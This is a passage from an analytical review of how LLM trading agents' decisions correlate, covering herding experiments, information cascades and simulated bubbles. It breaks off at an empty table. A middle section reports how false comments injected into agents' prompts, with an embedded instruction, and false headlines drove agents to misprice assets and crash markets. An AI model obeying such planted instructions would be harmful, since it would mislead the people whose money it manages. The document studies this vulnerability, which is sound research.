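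In their simulated markets, Ross and colleagues attribute the population-shared part mainly to traders starting with identical portfolios, which an experimenter could easily change. But the formula assigns every correlation between families to this part, including those caused by habits that rival models picked up from the same web pages. Varying the portfolios would leave those habits in place.

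### Seven models and 64 scenarios

The figures of 0.021 and 0.010 come from a panel of seven models that each responded to 64 scenarios. The scenarios varied the gap between price and value, the recent trend, price volatility and analysts' views. Ross and colleagues sampled each model five times per scenario and averaged its orders. They then fitted a line to each model's orders against the gap and correlated the residuals for each of the 21 pairs of models.

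They then tested whether more capable pairs were more alike, measuring capability by Elo score on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, and by score on MMLU-Pro, an exam covering many academic subjects. Correlation rose with the pair's average capability on both measures (t = 3.94 and t = 4.88). Capability and an indicator for a shared provider together explained 47% of the variation between pairs when capability was measured by Elo, and 58% when it was measured by MMLU-Pro. Coming from the same provider was not a significant predictor in either case (p = 0.39 and p = 0.28).

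The t-statistics probably overstate the evidence because the 21 pairs are not independent. Each of the seven models appears in six pairs, so one weak model that trades erratically lowers six correlations at once. The panel therefore contains closer to seven independent pieces of information than 21. A fairer test would shuffle the capability scores among the models and count how often a relationship as strong appears by chance.

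The finding about providers is weaker still. The paper lists eight models, two each from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but the panel had only seven. Whichever model was left out, only three of the 21 pairs could have shared a provider. Kim and colleagues found a provider effect on two leaderboards. Among 20 models that rated job applicants, the effect was not significant, although the estimate was about as large as on the smaller leaderboard. A study of seven models could easily miss a real effect. Three pairs are too few to support Ross and colleagues' conclusion that choosing models from more providers does not address the main cause of correlation.

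It is also unclear how much of the shared residual is a mistake. The scenarios contained trends and analysts' views, but the fitted line used only the gap. If every competent model buys a little more after favorable analyst reports, their residuals will be correlated even if the analysts are right. More capable models might then look more alike because they read the reports properly. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that residuals can reflect good reasoning.

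Fitting a straight line can also create correlation between the models' residuals. If all the models limit the size of their largest orders, their orders all fall below the line when the mispricing is large, so their residuals are correlated even though they are responding only to mispricing. A fit that includes all four features of the scenarios and allows for curves would show how much correlation remains.

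A higher correlation does not necessarily mean a higher risk floor, which is ρ multiplied by σ². If a better model doubles ρ from 0.3 to 0.6 but halves the residual variance σ², the floor stays the same. The regression on capability covers only ρ, not σ².

The panel's main limitation as a guide to a market of copies is that it compared different models. It also averaged five answers from each model, which removed four-fifths of the random variation that would make copies differ. Averaging does not change the absolute size of the floor, but it raises the correlation. For example, if the random part of a single answer had a variance of 0.01, single orders from two different models would have a correlation of about 0.34, and the limit would be 2.9 effective traders instead of the 2.1 for averaged orders.

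Fortuna and Bertalanič compared single answers from copies of the same model, though on estimation questions. The copies' answers had a correlation of 0.91, which makes thirty copies equivalent to 1.10 independent estimators. Thirty answers from different models, at a correlation of 0.59, would be equivalent to 1.65. Teams of thirty copies reduced the error of a single copy by a median of 1.7%. If each copy had been equally likely to err in either direction on every question, the reduction would have been between 74% and 79%.

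Panels of different models that judge text have produced numbers close to those of Ross and colleagues. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges and would limit any larger panel of the same kind to 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one if their errors had been independent. Human annotators on the same questions were equivalent to 5.8 independent judges.

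*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) used similar tasks and found that 32 models supplied only about two effective votes. Replacing some of the most accurate judges with weaker ones improved the group, because the best judges largely duplicated one another. In *SynthAVE* (2026), where 21 judges checked labels for online products, the effective number was 2.6. Errors were more correlated within a model family (0.53) than across families (0.34). None of these judges traded, but the similar results suggest that the seven-model panel's figure of about two is not specific to those models or to the line fitted to their orders.

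### When one provider has most of the users

The formula for M families assumes that they are equally large. Saurabh Kohli's *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) covers families of unequal size, in a market where AI agents manage money for millions of clients. Each agent's view of an asset has a component common to all models, one specific to its provider and one personal to the client. Let h be the personal share of the variance, and let ρₓ be the correlation between different providers' models once the personal component is removed. The views of two clients' agents then have a correlation of 1 − h if the clients share a provider and (1 − h)ρₓ if they don't.

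What remains is how often two clients share a provider. As with matching answers, the probability is a sum of squares, here of the market shares. Economists use this sum as a standard measure of concentration, written H. The average correlation between clients is therefore:

average correlation = (1 − h) × [ρₓ + (1 − ρₓ) × H]

With very many clients, the effective number is one divided by this value. Saurabh Kohli took ρₓ = 0.48 from Ross and colleagues' panel and set h to 0.4.

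| Provider shares | H | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbots: 80.5%, 10.9%, 5.9%, 1.8%, 1.0% | 0.66 | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Enterprise spending: 40%, 27%, 21%, many small providers | 0.28 | 0.38 | 2.7 |
| Unlimited number of tiny providers | 0 | 0.29 | 3.5 |

Breaking up the market completely would thus raise the effective number only from 2.0 to 3.5. These numbers measure how similar the agents' views are, and in Kohli's simulations that similarity was a poor predictor of how large market-wide sell-offs were.

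The algebra is sound, but the results depend heavily on h, for which Saurabh Kohli gives no source. Some of the simulations vary h from 0.2 to 0.9, and the effective number at consumer shares then runs from 1.5 to 12. The figure of 2.0 therefore results mostly from assuming that personal circumstances account for 40% of the variation in views.

The value of ρₓ affects the ceiling more than the consumer figure. If it were 0.2, the consumer figure would rise only to 2.3, but the ceiling, reached with an unlimited number of providers, would be equivalent to 8.3 independent investors. Diversifying providers would then achieve much more, so the doubts about the panel's correlation also apply to any conclusion that diversity is nearly useless.

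The market shares don't measure trading. The consumer shares come from Statcounter, a web analytics company, which counts the visits that chatbots send to other websites and leaves out Grok because Grok doesn't provide the necessary data (*ChatGPT falls to all-time low*, 2026). Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) measures traffic to the AI services instead, and gives ChatGPT about 53% and Gemini more than a quarter. With those shares, H would be roughly 0.35 to 0.4 and the effective number about 2.5.

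The enterprise shares are estimates of company spending on access to models. In *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) based them on a survey of about 500 American decision-makers and on published accounts. They attribute Anthropic's lead largely to coding, so that lead is weak evidence of whose models manage portfolios.

A provider's influence on prices depends on how much money its agents move. One fund with a billion dollars has more influence than many thousands of people asking a chatbot about their savings. Several chatbots with different names may also run on the same model. Saurabh Kohli notes that large-scale data on how such agents trade do not yet exist.

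## What happens when all traders read the same information

Most of the correlations in these calculations come from models that received the same questions or scenarios. Reading the same news can make traders act alike even if they use different models, while copies of one model might trade quite differently if each read different news. Experimenters can vary the input while keeping the model the same.

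Bikhchandani and Sharma consider it efficient for human investors to respond to the same news in the same way. If interest rates suddenly rise, for example, shares become less attractive and many investors sell at the same time. But this is efficient only if the news is true. If the same investors all believed a false report about interest rates, they would also sell at the same time, and the price would be wrong.

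### Changing how many documents traders share

Many language-model agents use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents for a few that seem relevant and adds them to the prompt before the agent answers. Agents that search the same collection with similar questions will receive many of the same documents.

In *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, Song controlled how much information the agents shared with an overlap ratio, the fraction of retrieved documents they had in common, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The agents saw identical minute-by-minute cryptocurrency data, traded under fixed, cautious risk limits and could not communicate. Song presented the work in April 2026 at FINAI@ICLR2026, a workshop on AI in finance that welcomed preliminary results.

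As the overlap rose from 0 to 1, the average correlation between two agents' actions rose from 0.04 to 0.41. By the formula for the effective number of traders, a hundred agents are equivalent to 20 independent ones at a correlation of 0.04, but only 2.4 at 0.41. Their average order then swings almost three times as widely, if individual orders vary as much as before.

Song also found that the agents' combined positions became more volatile and that their actions followed the market more closely. Sharing documents made the agents more alike but did not consistently raise their average profits. Song calls this herding, but the agents had no way to follow one another, so they were responding similarly to the same documents.

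If all the agents ran on one model, the correlation of 0.04 is evidence that a shared model is not enough to make traders act alike. The agents also shared market data, yet their actions were almost uncorrelated until they read some of the same documents. Copies of a model apply the same rule for turning text into orders, so they need similar text to place similar orders. This fits the correlation of 0.59 that Begin and colleagues found between copies of Llama working separately, because those copies were answering identical questions.

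However, Song's abstract does not identify the model, give the number of agents or specify whether they all ran on the same model. If they ran on several, the 0.04 correlation is weak evidence of how copies of one model behave. It is also an average over many minutes, so it would hardly change if agents acted independently almost all the time but all sold in the few minutes of a crisis. The ratio would count two articles about the same event as different documents, so traders with separate news feeds may share more information than it suggests.

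The experiment was a backtest, so the agents traded against recorded prices that their orders could not change. The agents therefore could not influence one another through prices, but Song also could not observe whether shared documents make prices less stable. The extra volatility was in the agents' positions, so any claim that it would make a market fragile is an inference.

### The same news read by different models

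Repeating Song's experiment with several models would show how much of the rise in correlation depends on the model. Li and Bandyopadhyay offer a partial answer. After reading an announcement of new shares, agents in all-Mistral markets only bought, and agents in all-Qwen markets only sold. When the same announcement went to 30 markets that mixed Mistral, Qwen and Llama agents, all the orders went in one direction in only 4 of them. Every agent had read the same text, so a common text was not enough to produce one-sided trading.

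In a later study, Li and Bandyopadhyay found that a common text could move different models in the same direction. They wrote two versions of each of six new announcements, including a customer contract and the sale of a division. One version contained only the facts, and the other added one favorable and one unfavorable opinion about them. They ran 1,500 pairs of markets for each announcement. On average, the opinions made all three model families trade less, and buy orders fell by more than half. Net purchases fell from about six shares per market to about zero. When they repeated the experiment with new wording, net purchases again fell for all six announcements. The version with opinions was also longer, so the models may have been responding to the length.

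In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 agents simulated accounts of $100,000 each and let them trade at live US prices for seven days in October 2026. Forty of them, ten on each of four models, had no contact with other agents. They had the same instructions and tools, and they delegated research to assistants that ran on the same set of models.

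All ten isolated agents on Anthropic's Opus 5.5 bought shares in the chipmaker TSM, and five of them bought at the same price in the same second. Five of the ten agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro and two of the ten on Grok 4.6 bought it. The agents chose what to research, so they did not all read the same things, but the gap between models suggests the model mattered as well as the news. Across all their trading, agents agreed much less often than they did on TSM. Two isolated agents on the same model placed an order in the same stock and direction on 11% of mornings.

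As in Song's backtest, these agents' orders had no effect on prices. Finding out whether common information makes prices better or worse requires a test in which orders move prices.

### An accurate signal

Ross and colleagues simulated a market for one asset over 100 rounds. The asset's fundamental value started at $100, jumped to $120 in round 33 and fell to $90 in round 66. Each market had noise traders and traders built on a single language model, either Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. A market maker quoted prices 0.5% apart around the current price. Each language-model trader saw the current and recent prices, its own cash and shares, and a slightly noisy estimate of the fundamental value.

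Tracking error, the average distance between the price and fundamental value, fell steadily with all three models as language models replaced noise traders. When only language models were trading, the error was still about $1.33 with Gemini, $1.69 with Haiku and $2.10 with Sonnet.

This order matches how strongly each model responded to mispricing: λ was about 1.51 for Gemini, 1.25 for Haiku and 1.15 for Sonnet. If the average order is λ times the gap between value and price, the price rule gives:

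new gap = (1 − δλ) × old gap

When δλ is below 1, a higher λ closes the gap between price and fundamental value faster. When δλ is above 1, the price overshoots, and above 2 the gap grows every round. The most aggressive model therefore did best in this market but could do worst in a thinner one, where δ is larger.

The test was fairly easy because the traders received an estimate of fundamental value and only had to buy below it and sell above it, while the noise traders they replaced ignored value. Even so, the result shows that similar traders can keep a price close to fundamental value when the information they share is accurate.

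### One round with a correct and a false signal

Suppose the price is $100 and fundamental value has just jumped to $120. Each language-model trader buys or sells 1.2 shares for every dollar of mispricing it perceives. Ross and colleagues give no value for δ, so this example uses 0.5.

When the signal is correct, each trader sees a gap of $20 and buys 24 shares. If all the traders are language models, net orders per trader are also 24, and the price rises by 0.5 × 24, or $12, to $112. The error falls from $20 to $8.

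Now suppose that everyone reads that the signal is far too high and marks it down by a quarter, to $90. Each trader thinks the share is overpriced by $10 and sells 12 shares. The price falls by $6 to $94, and the error grows from $20 to $26.

If half the traders are noise traders whose orders cancel out, the price moves half as far in either case:

| Share of language-model traders | Price after the correct signal | Price after the false signal |
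|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $100 |
| Half | $106 | $97 |
| All | $112 | $94 |

The traders follow the same rule in both columns. Whether adding traders makes the price more or less accurate depends only on whether the signal they read is correct. If the rounds continue and nothing else changes, the price settles at $120 with the correct signal and at $90 with the false one.

The outcome also depends on whether all traders read the same information. If half the traders in an all-language-model market received the correct signal and half received the false one, those with the correct signal would more than offset the others. The average order would be a purchase of 6 shares, and the price would rise to $103.

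### Eight false comments every round

In their other simulation, Ross and colleagues kept the jumps in value and the price rule but added eight market comments to every language-model trader's prompt in every round. In one condition the comments were generic, some negative and some positive, for example that analysts were concerned or that the company had beaten earnings expectations. In the other, all eight claimed that the signal overstated the asset's value by 25% to 30% and told the traders to use the lower estimate. The models were Haiku, Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

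With the generic comments, all three models kept the price closer to fundamental value than noise traders did. With the false comments, the pricing error rose steeply as language models replaced noise traders. When only language models traded, the error was five to seven times as large as when only noise traders did.

This error is surprisingly large. Noise traders push the price up as often as down, so a price that starts at $100 stays there on average. Fundamental value is $20 away for about a third of the rounds and $10 away for another third, so the average error with noise traders is at least about $10. The error with language models is five to seven times that, or at least $50 to $70. If the language models had only moved the price to the comments' estimate, the average error would have been about $26 to $31. They seem to have pushed it well beyond that estimate, and Ross and colleagues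 do not explain why. The agents may have treated the repeated comments as a reason to sell at any price.

Ross and colleagues also counted how often an order moved the price towards fundamental value. With the generic comments, every order did. With the false comments, the figure was 54% for Haiku, 68% for Gemini and 42% for Sonnet. Agents can score close to 50% without trading at random. For example, a trader who wrongly thinks a $120 share is worth $90 sells at $95, which pushes the price away from $120, but buys at $85, which pushes it towards $120.

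If mistakes were independent, a large crowd would reduce the error in the price even if each trader were right only 54% of the time. Of a hundred traders with orders of equal size, about 54 would push the price the right way and 46 the wrong way. The damage comes from many traders being wrong in the same round. Ross and colleagues call the errors fully correlated because all the agents read the same comments, but that is probably too strong, since Song's agents had a correlation of only 0.41 when they shared every document.

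They also attribute these errors to the part of the residual shared across the population, which mixing models cannot reduce. But each market contained only one model, and the models differed considerably in accuracy, so some of the response to the comments may be specific to each model.

Sonnet, the most capable model tested, had the largest error with the accurate signal and the lowest accuracy with the false comments. Three models are too few to link either result to capability.

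### How far the result can be trusted

The false comments differed from the generic ones in more than accuracy. They all agreed with one another, attacked the signal the traders relied on and included an instruction. A language model might follow that instruction just because it is in the prompt, without being persuaded by the claim behind it. Testing false comments without the instruction would show how much of the damage came from misinformation and how much from the traders following the instruction.

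Ross and colleagues ran each condition three times in this simulation and five times in the one with the accurate signal. An error five to seven times as large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only three runs, but the difference between 54% and 68% accuracy might be. They tested only a false story that made the asset look overvalued. A story that made it look undervalued would cause buying instead, which is limited by traders' cash rather than their shares.

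The market also had few ways to correct itself. When only language models were trading, nobody except the market maker could take the other side, and the market maker just followed the current price. In a real market, investors with other information could buy a share that had fallen far below its value. Ross and colleagues did not test whether other prompts, such as a warning that commentary may be false, would protect the traders.

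*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* tests some of these conditions in a market where value traders buy whenever the price is below fundamental value. A single false headline still caused crashes (falls to at least 5% below fundamental value), but the price recovered within minutes. Giving the agents different investor personas prevented most crashes in a market with 200 agents, but none in one with 400.

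The same simulation also varied how many agents received the headline. With 200 agents, the market crashed in 93% of runs when nearly all of them received it and in none when only half did. With 400 agents, the market crashed in every run in both cases, because even half of them made 200 sellers. Prices in this market respond to total orders, so the number of agents who read the headline matters more than the proportion who do.

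Even when the news was true and fundamental value fell by 8%, 400 agents pushed the price a further 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value. The agents in Ross and colleagues' market had an estimate of value, so they could trade less as the price approached it. In the headline market, agents who decided to sell sold their whole position in one order, and they could not tell from the news how low the price should go.

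## Copying other traders

The false comments and headlines misled traders who had all read the same thing. Traders who receive different information can still make the same mistake if they see one another's trades. In an information cascade, earlier trades outweigh each new trader's own information, so the new trader copies them. This is herding in the strict sense, and it can happen even when every trader reasons correctly.

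### How a cascade starts and how prices can stop it

Suppose an asset is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, and traders decide one after another whether to buy or sell a unit at a fixed price of 50. Each trader sees all earlier trades and receives a private signal, good or bad, that is right 70% of the time.

1. The first trader gets a good signal. The chance that the asset is worth 100 is now 70%, so she buys.
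2. The second trader can tell that the first signal was good, and his own is good too. The chance rises to 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or 84%, so he buys. (If his signal had been bad, the two would have cancelled out. Assume that he would then have followed his own signal and sold.)
3. The third trader gets a bad signal. The two purchases reveal two good signals, and her bad signal cancels only one of them. The chance is therefore 70%, so the asset is worth 70 to her and costs 50. She buys, against her own signal.
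4. The fourth trader learns nothing from the third purchase, because the third trader would have bought with either signal. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him.

*Steering the Herd* (2025) gives the general condition for a cascade, which begins when the public belief exceeds the accuracy of a single signal. The public belief is the probability that someone who had seen only the trades would assign. Here it is 84%, and the signal's accuracy is 70%. Once the cascade begins, trades no longer reveal anything about the traders' signals.

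About 16% of cascades go the wrong way. The first two signals are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. If they differ, the trades cancel out and the process starts again, so 9 out of every 58 cascades are wrong. A majority vote among a hundred such signals would almost never be wrong.

A price that responds to each trade can prevent this. Suppose a market maker sets the price at the asset's expected value given the trades so far. After two purchases the price is 84. The third trader, with her bad signal, still values the asset at 70, which is now below the price, so she sells. With a good signal she would value it at 93 and buy. Every trader follows their own signal, so every trade adds information and no cascade starts.

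This works only if the market maker knows that the traders are informed. In Avery and Zemsky's 1998 model, there may be no news, in which case the asset is worth 50 and everyone trades at random. If there is a 15% chance of news, and 95% of traders receive a signal when there is news, the market maker sees only a 14% chance that a purchase came from an informed trader. Two purchases then raise the price only from 50 to 58. A trader who receives a signal knows that there is news, so she infers much more from the same two purchases. Even with a bad signal, she values the asset at 69 and profits by joining the herd. The price rises slowly as others buy, and it may eventually get high enough for traders to act on bad signals again.

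### Language models in a trading laboratory

Cipriani and Guarino, who estimated the amount of herding in Ashland's shares, also tested this theory in a laboratory. Their 2009 experiment used 32 professionals from financial institutions in London, in four groups of eight. Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, replaced the professionals with language models.

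In each of eight trading periods, every trader saw the price and the past trades and stated what it would do with a good signal and what it would do with a bad one. A computer then picked one trader, drew its signal and carried out the matching decision. A trader that would buy in both cases is ignoring its signal, so the experimenters could identify a cascade without guessing at motives.

According to their full paper, Hansen and Lee ran the whole experiment separately on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro, then averaged the results. The results for each model therefore come from a single-model market, but the averages combine all four models and don't isolate the behavior of copies of one model. The conference slides describe the 32 traders as the average response of the four models, which wrongly suggests that the models jointly controlled each trader.

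In one treatment, everyone knew there was news, so theory predicts no herding. In another, there was a 15% chance of news, as in the example above, so herding is sometimes profitable.

| Decision | Professionals, news certain | Models, news certain | Professionals, news uncertain | Models, news uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the signal ("rational") | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Followed one signal, no trade on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
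| Same trade on either signal (cascade) | 19.0% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
| – with the majority (herding) | 4.9% | 0% | 6.2% | 0% |
| – against the majority (contrarian) | 8.9% | 9.4% | 2.4% | 0% |
| No trade on either signal | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Traded against both signals (error) | 3.4% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

The remaining cascade decisions came when earlier purchases and sales were equal, so there was no majority to follow. Hansen and Lee used simulations to estimate the split between herding and contrarian trades among the professionals, because the 2009 paper did not report it in full.

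None of the models herded in either treatment. Hansen and Lee conclude that wider use of such models could lead to fewer bubbles. But the models' written reasoning suggests that they avoided herding mainly because they ignored the other traders. Most of them valued the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, whatever had happened before. Llama 3, however, rarely calculated a value this way, and it mentioned past trades more often.

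This shortcut also explains the contrarian trades. A trader who values the asset at 30 after a bad signal still sees it as cheap at 15.52. Two traders in one session bought at that price regardless of their signal, although the long run of earlier sales was strong evidence that the asset was worthless. When the price was exactly 30, all the Claude 3.5 traders in one session declined to trade on a bad signal because they saw no profit. These copies behaved alike because they made the same mistake about the price, so this is a common response rather than imitation.

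The same shortcut makes the models look almost perfectly rational when news is uncertain. The price stayed close to 50 in that treatment, so a trader who valued the asset at 70 or 30 always bought on a good signal and sold on a bad one. Hansen and Lee call this rational, but herding had a higher expected profit in 37% of the decisions. In one case the price was 62, and Claude 3.7 would have sold on a bad signal because it valued the asset at 30. A trader who took the earlier trades into account would have valued it at 83. Herding also had a higher expected profit in about 40% of the professionals' decisions, but they herded in only about 4%.

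Hansen and Lee then told the models in the prompt when herding was optimal. With uncertain news, the models herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. In simulations of longer markets based on these decisions, the typical pricing error shrank faster than with the original models, but the average error did not fall to zero because a few herds started from wrong signals and carried the price far from the asset's value. So whether the models herd depends on their instructions, and the higher payoff would give a trading firm a reason to change them.

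In another variation, red stood for a good signal and green for a bad one. Every Claude 3.5 trader traded the wrong way on both signals, while Claude 3.7 was unaffected. A market of Claude 3.5 copies would have moved in the wrong direction without any trader copying another.

A model's 256 decisions are far from independent, so the percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. Each model produced only four price histories per treatment, and Hansen and Lee used the same asset values, signals and order of traders for all four models. The finding that the models did not herd is still fairly convincing, because it also held over 20 trading periods and when the price stayed fixed at 50. At the fixed price, more than 99% of decisions followed the signal, although herding would have been optimal in more than a third of them.

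### Choosing songs when earlier choices are visible

Language models can follow a crowd much more readily when they have no clear signal of their own. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji et al., 2026) adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs. The study tested 13 models, each in populations of its own copies. Agents with different ages, countries and musical tastes saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, chose four, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend.

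For each model, 1,440 agents chose songs without information about other agents. Eight groups of 720 saw how often earlier agents in their group had recommended each song, with the titles in random order (weak influence). Eight more groups saw the same counts with the most recommended songs at the top (strong influence). The counts started at zero in each group, so the group's first few agents determined which songs led early.

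Hashemi and colleagues compared each song's share of recommendations in a group, p, with its share among the agents who chose independently, q:

divergence = sum over all songs of p × ln(p / q)

The divergence is 0 if the counts make no difference. If two songs are equally popular without counts but one gets 90% of the recommendations with counts, the divergence is 0.37. The models' average divergence was about nine times that of the people in Music Lab under weak influence and four times under strong influence. Under strong influence, GPT-5 came close to the human level, while Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, diverged more than eight times as much.

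The multiples of nine and four probably exaggerate how much more the models copied. The models' independent choices were already more concentrated on a few songs than people's, which left many songs with a very small q. A song that rises to a 20% share adds 1.06 to the divergence if its q was 0.1%, but only 0.60 if its q was 1%. Similar tastes among instances of the same model can therefore inflate a measure meant to capture copying. The human participants also listened to other songs and downloaded them, so Hashemi and colleagues treat the human results only as a rough benchmark.

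They also measured how much a song's share differed between groups that ran on the same model and started under the same conditions, which avoids the problem of tiny shares. The difference was more than twice as large for models that do not write out their reasoning before answering as for people, but only modestly larger for reasoning models than for people. Under strong influence, it was slightly smaller for GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 than for people.

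The first 30 agents in a group had a lasting effect. With Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, their recommendations correlated at 0.998 with those of the next 690 agents. Songs' popularity when agents saw counts correlated at only 0.12 with their popularity when agents didn't. Early choices predicted final popularity better than independent choices did for all 13 models under strong influence, and for all except GPT-5 under weak influence. Among people, this happened only under strong influence.

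A high correlation with early choices does not prove copying, because agents with the same tastes would choose similar songs early and late even if they saw no counts. For GPT-5 under weak influence, the correlation was 0.82 with early choices and 0.89 with independent ones, so shared taste could explain most of the correlation with early choices, but it clearly cannot for Gemma 3 4B.

In 15 of the 16 human groups, popularity also matched independent tastes more closely in the second half than in the first. Among the models, the change varied in direction and averaged close to zero under strong influence. Longer runs might have brought the models' choices somewhat closer to their independent tastes, but 720 agents were not enough.

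Songs in this market competed for recommendations, but they had no prices, and agents earned nothing for choosing well. No rising price discouraged agents from joining the crowd. There was also no correct answer, so it is hard to call following the crowd a mistake. The experiment shows how easily copies of the same model amplify an early lead, but not how often traders would do so with money at stake.

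### Instructing traders to follow the majority

In *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) had agents trade five US stocks at 2024 prices, using either company accounts or price trends to decide what to buy. Every ten trading days, each agent learned how many others used each style and could switch styles.

The experiment used 32 agents on each of four models. Half of the agents had a prompt meant to give them a tendency to herd, and the other half had a neutral one. If the herding prompt worked, the agents that had it should have switched styles mainly when the other style was popular. The two halves differed significantly only for Qwen-2.5-72B (p = 0.04), where an agent with the herding prompt had a higher herding score than one without it in 68% of comparisons. For GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek, the figure was 54% or 55%, little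 better than chance.

Even the result for Qwen is weak. With four models tested at the 5% level, the chance that at least one would appear significant by luck is nearly one in five. The measure does seem to detect herding, since a traditional simulation with programmed herding rules scored 81%. Li and colleagues therefore found that prompts telling models to herd mostly failed, which is little evidence about whether models herd without being told to. Their agents also could not move prices, so their trades created no price trend for others to follow.

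### Why models herd in one experiment and not in another

Models followed the crowd when choosing songs but not in the trading laboratory. A likely reason is that Hansen and Lee's trading models could do a simple calculation with their own signal, while the agents choosing songs had only vague tastes and a list of precise counts. The lack of song prices doesn't explain the difference, because Hansen and Lee's models ignored earlier trades even when the price never moved.

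*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) supports this. Nine models received a private signal and the decisions of one to three advisers, and the researchers estimated how much weight the models gave each. A weight of 1 is correct, a lower weight means the model relied on the evidence too little, and a higher weight means it relied on it too much. In an investment task where every source was right 70% of the time, the weights were 0.85 for the model's own signal and 0.71 for each adviser. In a legal task where every source was right 55% of the time, the weights were 0.81 for the model's own signal and about 1.55 for each adviser.

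With the investment weights, two advisers outweigh a contrary signal (1.42 against 0.85), so a cascade would start with the third trader, as in the theory. With the legal weights, one adviser is enough, so a cascade would start after a single decision. The accuracy and the story both changed between the two cases, so the legal wording could be responsible for the difference.

The investment task resembles Hansen and Lee's fixed-price market, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet took part in both. The main difference is that the investment prompt stated how accurate the other analysts were, while Hansen and Lee's traders saw only past purchases and sales and had to infer other traders' signals from them. Most of the models did not make that inference. More capable models may well make it, and they would then herd when herding is profitable.

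### More capable models copy less but agree more

In the song experiment, more capable models were less influenced by the counts. Hashemi and colleagues ranked the 13 models by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of reasoning, coding and other tasks. The correlation between a model's rank and its divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, where it narrowly missed statistical significance. Reasoning models scored much higher on average, so the experiment can't separate the effect of general capability from that of reasoning before answering.

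This need not conflict with Ross and colleagues, who found that more capable models in a seven-model panel made more similar trading decisions. The models in that panel never saw one another's orders, so their similarity could not come from imitation. Hashemi and colleagues measured how far visible counts moved a population away from its own independent choices, which leaves out any existing agreement. If every copy recommended the same four songs with or without counts, the divergence would be zero, and the population would appear immune to herding even though its choices were identical.

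Both patterns appear in the song experiment, where the reasoning models had more in common to begin with and copied less. Without counts, their recommendations were more concentrated on a few songs, with an average score of 0.53 against 0.40 for the other models. A score of 0 means that all songs are equally popular, and a score near 1 means that a few get almost all the recommendations. Showing the counts also changed the reasoning models' recommendations less. Concentration is only a rough measure of agreement between agents, and this is a comparison of five models with eight, but the result fits the idea that a model with firmer judgments needs less guidance from others. Copies of such a model will still act alike if they share those judgments.

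Repeating a simulation helps to distinguish imitation from independent agreement. Outcomes vary between runs when agents imitate one another, because the result depends on which agents happen to act first, but tend to be similar when agents respond alike to the same information.

Some evidence suggests that better models do not always resist copying other agents. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that when models with at least 70 billion parameters judged applications in sequence, they agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors. It attributes this to later agents adopting the first agent's decision. However, size is only a rough guide to capability, and agents that read the same application might have made the same error without seeing the first decision.

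## Prices in markets filled with copies of one model

Copies of a model share a way of valuing an asset even if none of them imitates another. When their orders move the price, that shared method largely determines where the price goes. If every copy calculates the fundamental value and trades on it, the price stays close to that value. If every copy predicts that a recent rise will continue, they buy and push the price up further. Experimenters have seen both outcomes in single-model markets, and which one occurs can depend on small details of the model or the set-up.

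### Twenty copies and a share worth 14

Henning and colleagues used a type of market in which people often produce bubbles, based on a 1988 experiment by Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams. They ran three markets for each of six models, with twenty copies of the model in each market, and 19 markets with a total of 342 people. The traders knew that each share would pay 14 at the end.

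Mispricing here is the average squared difference between the price and 14, the value of a share. A price that is always 2 too high scores 4, and one that is always 10 too high scores 100. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.54 and GPT-4o 0.79, so their prices were typically within one unit of the right one. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 3.1, Mistral Large 5.7, Grok-2 17.3 and GPT-3.5 26.4. The average price path of the human markets scored 430. People paid 31 on average for a share, and as much as 102.

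The GPT-3.5 score is doubtful because Henning and colleagues also report that prices in those markets averaged 16.5 with a standard deviation of 0.9, which would give a score of about 7. Both scores are far below the human one.

In the Gemini markets, the price was too low much of the time and fell to 7 at one point. At that price, the average dividend of 0.70 is a return of 10% per round, twice what cash earned, and the share would still pay 14 at the end. A trader with a different view could easily have profited by buying, but none of the twenty copies bought enough to bring the price back quickly.

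The copies' portfolios also had similar values, with a standard deviation of about 5 to 7 units in a market where a trader who never bought or sold would have finished with about 674. Henning and colleagues take this as a sign that copies follow more uniform strategies than people do. But it is weak evidence when shares trade at their fundamental value of 14. A share bought at that price earns on average what the cash would have earned, so traders with quite different strategies can still end up with similar wealth.

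### The same market with fourteen models

In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) ran almost the same market with fourteen models, several of them newer. Twenty copies traded for twenty rounds instead of thirty, and Ouyang and Sui stated outright in the prompt that the share was always worth exactly 14. Mispricing, measured the same way, ranged from almost zero to more than 100.

| Developer | Mean squared mispricing |
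|---|---|
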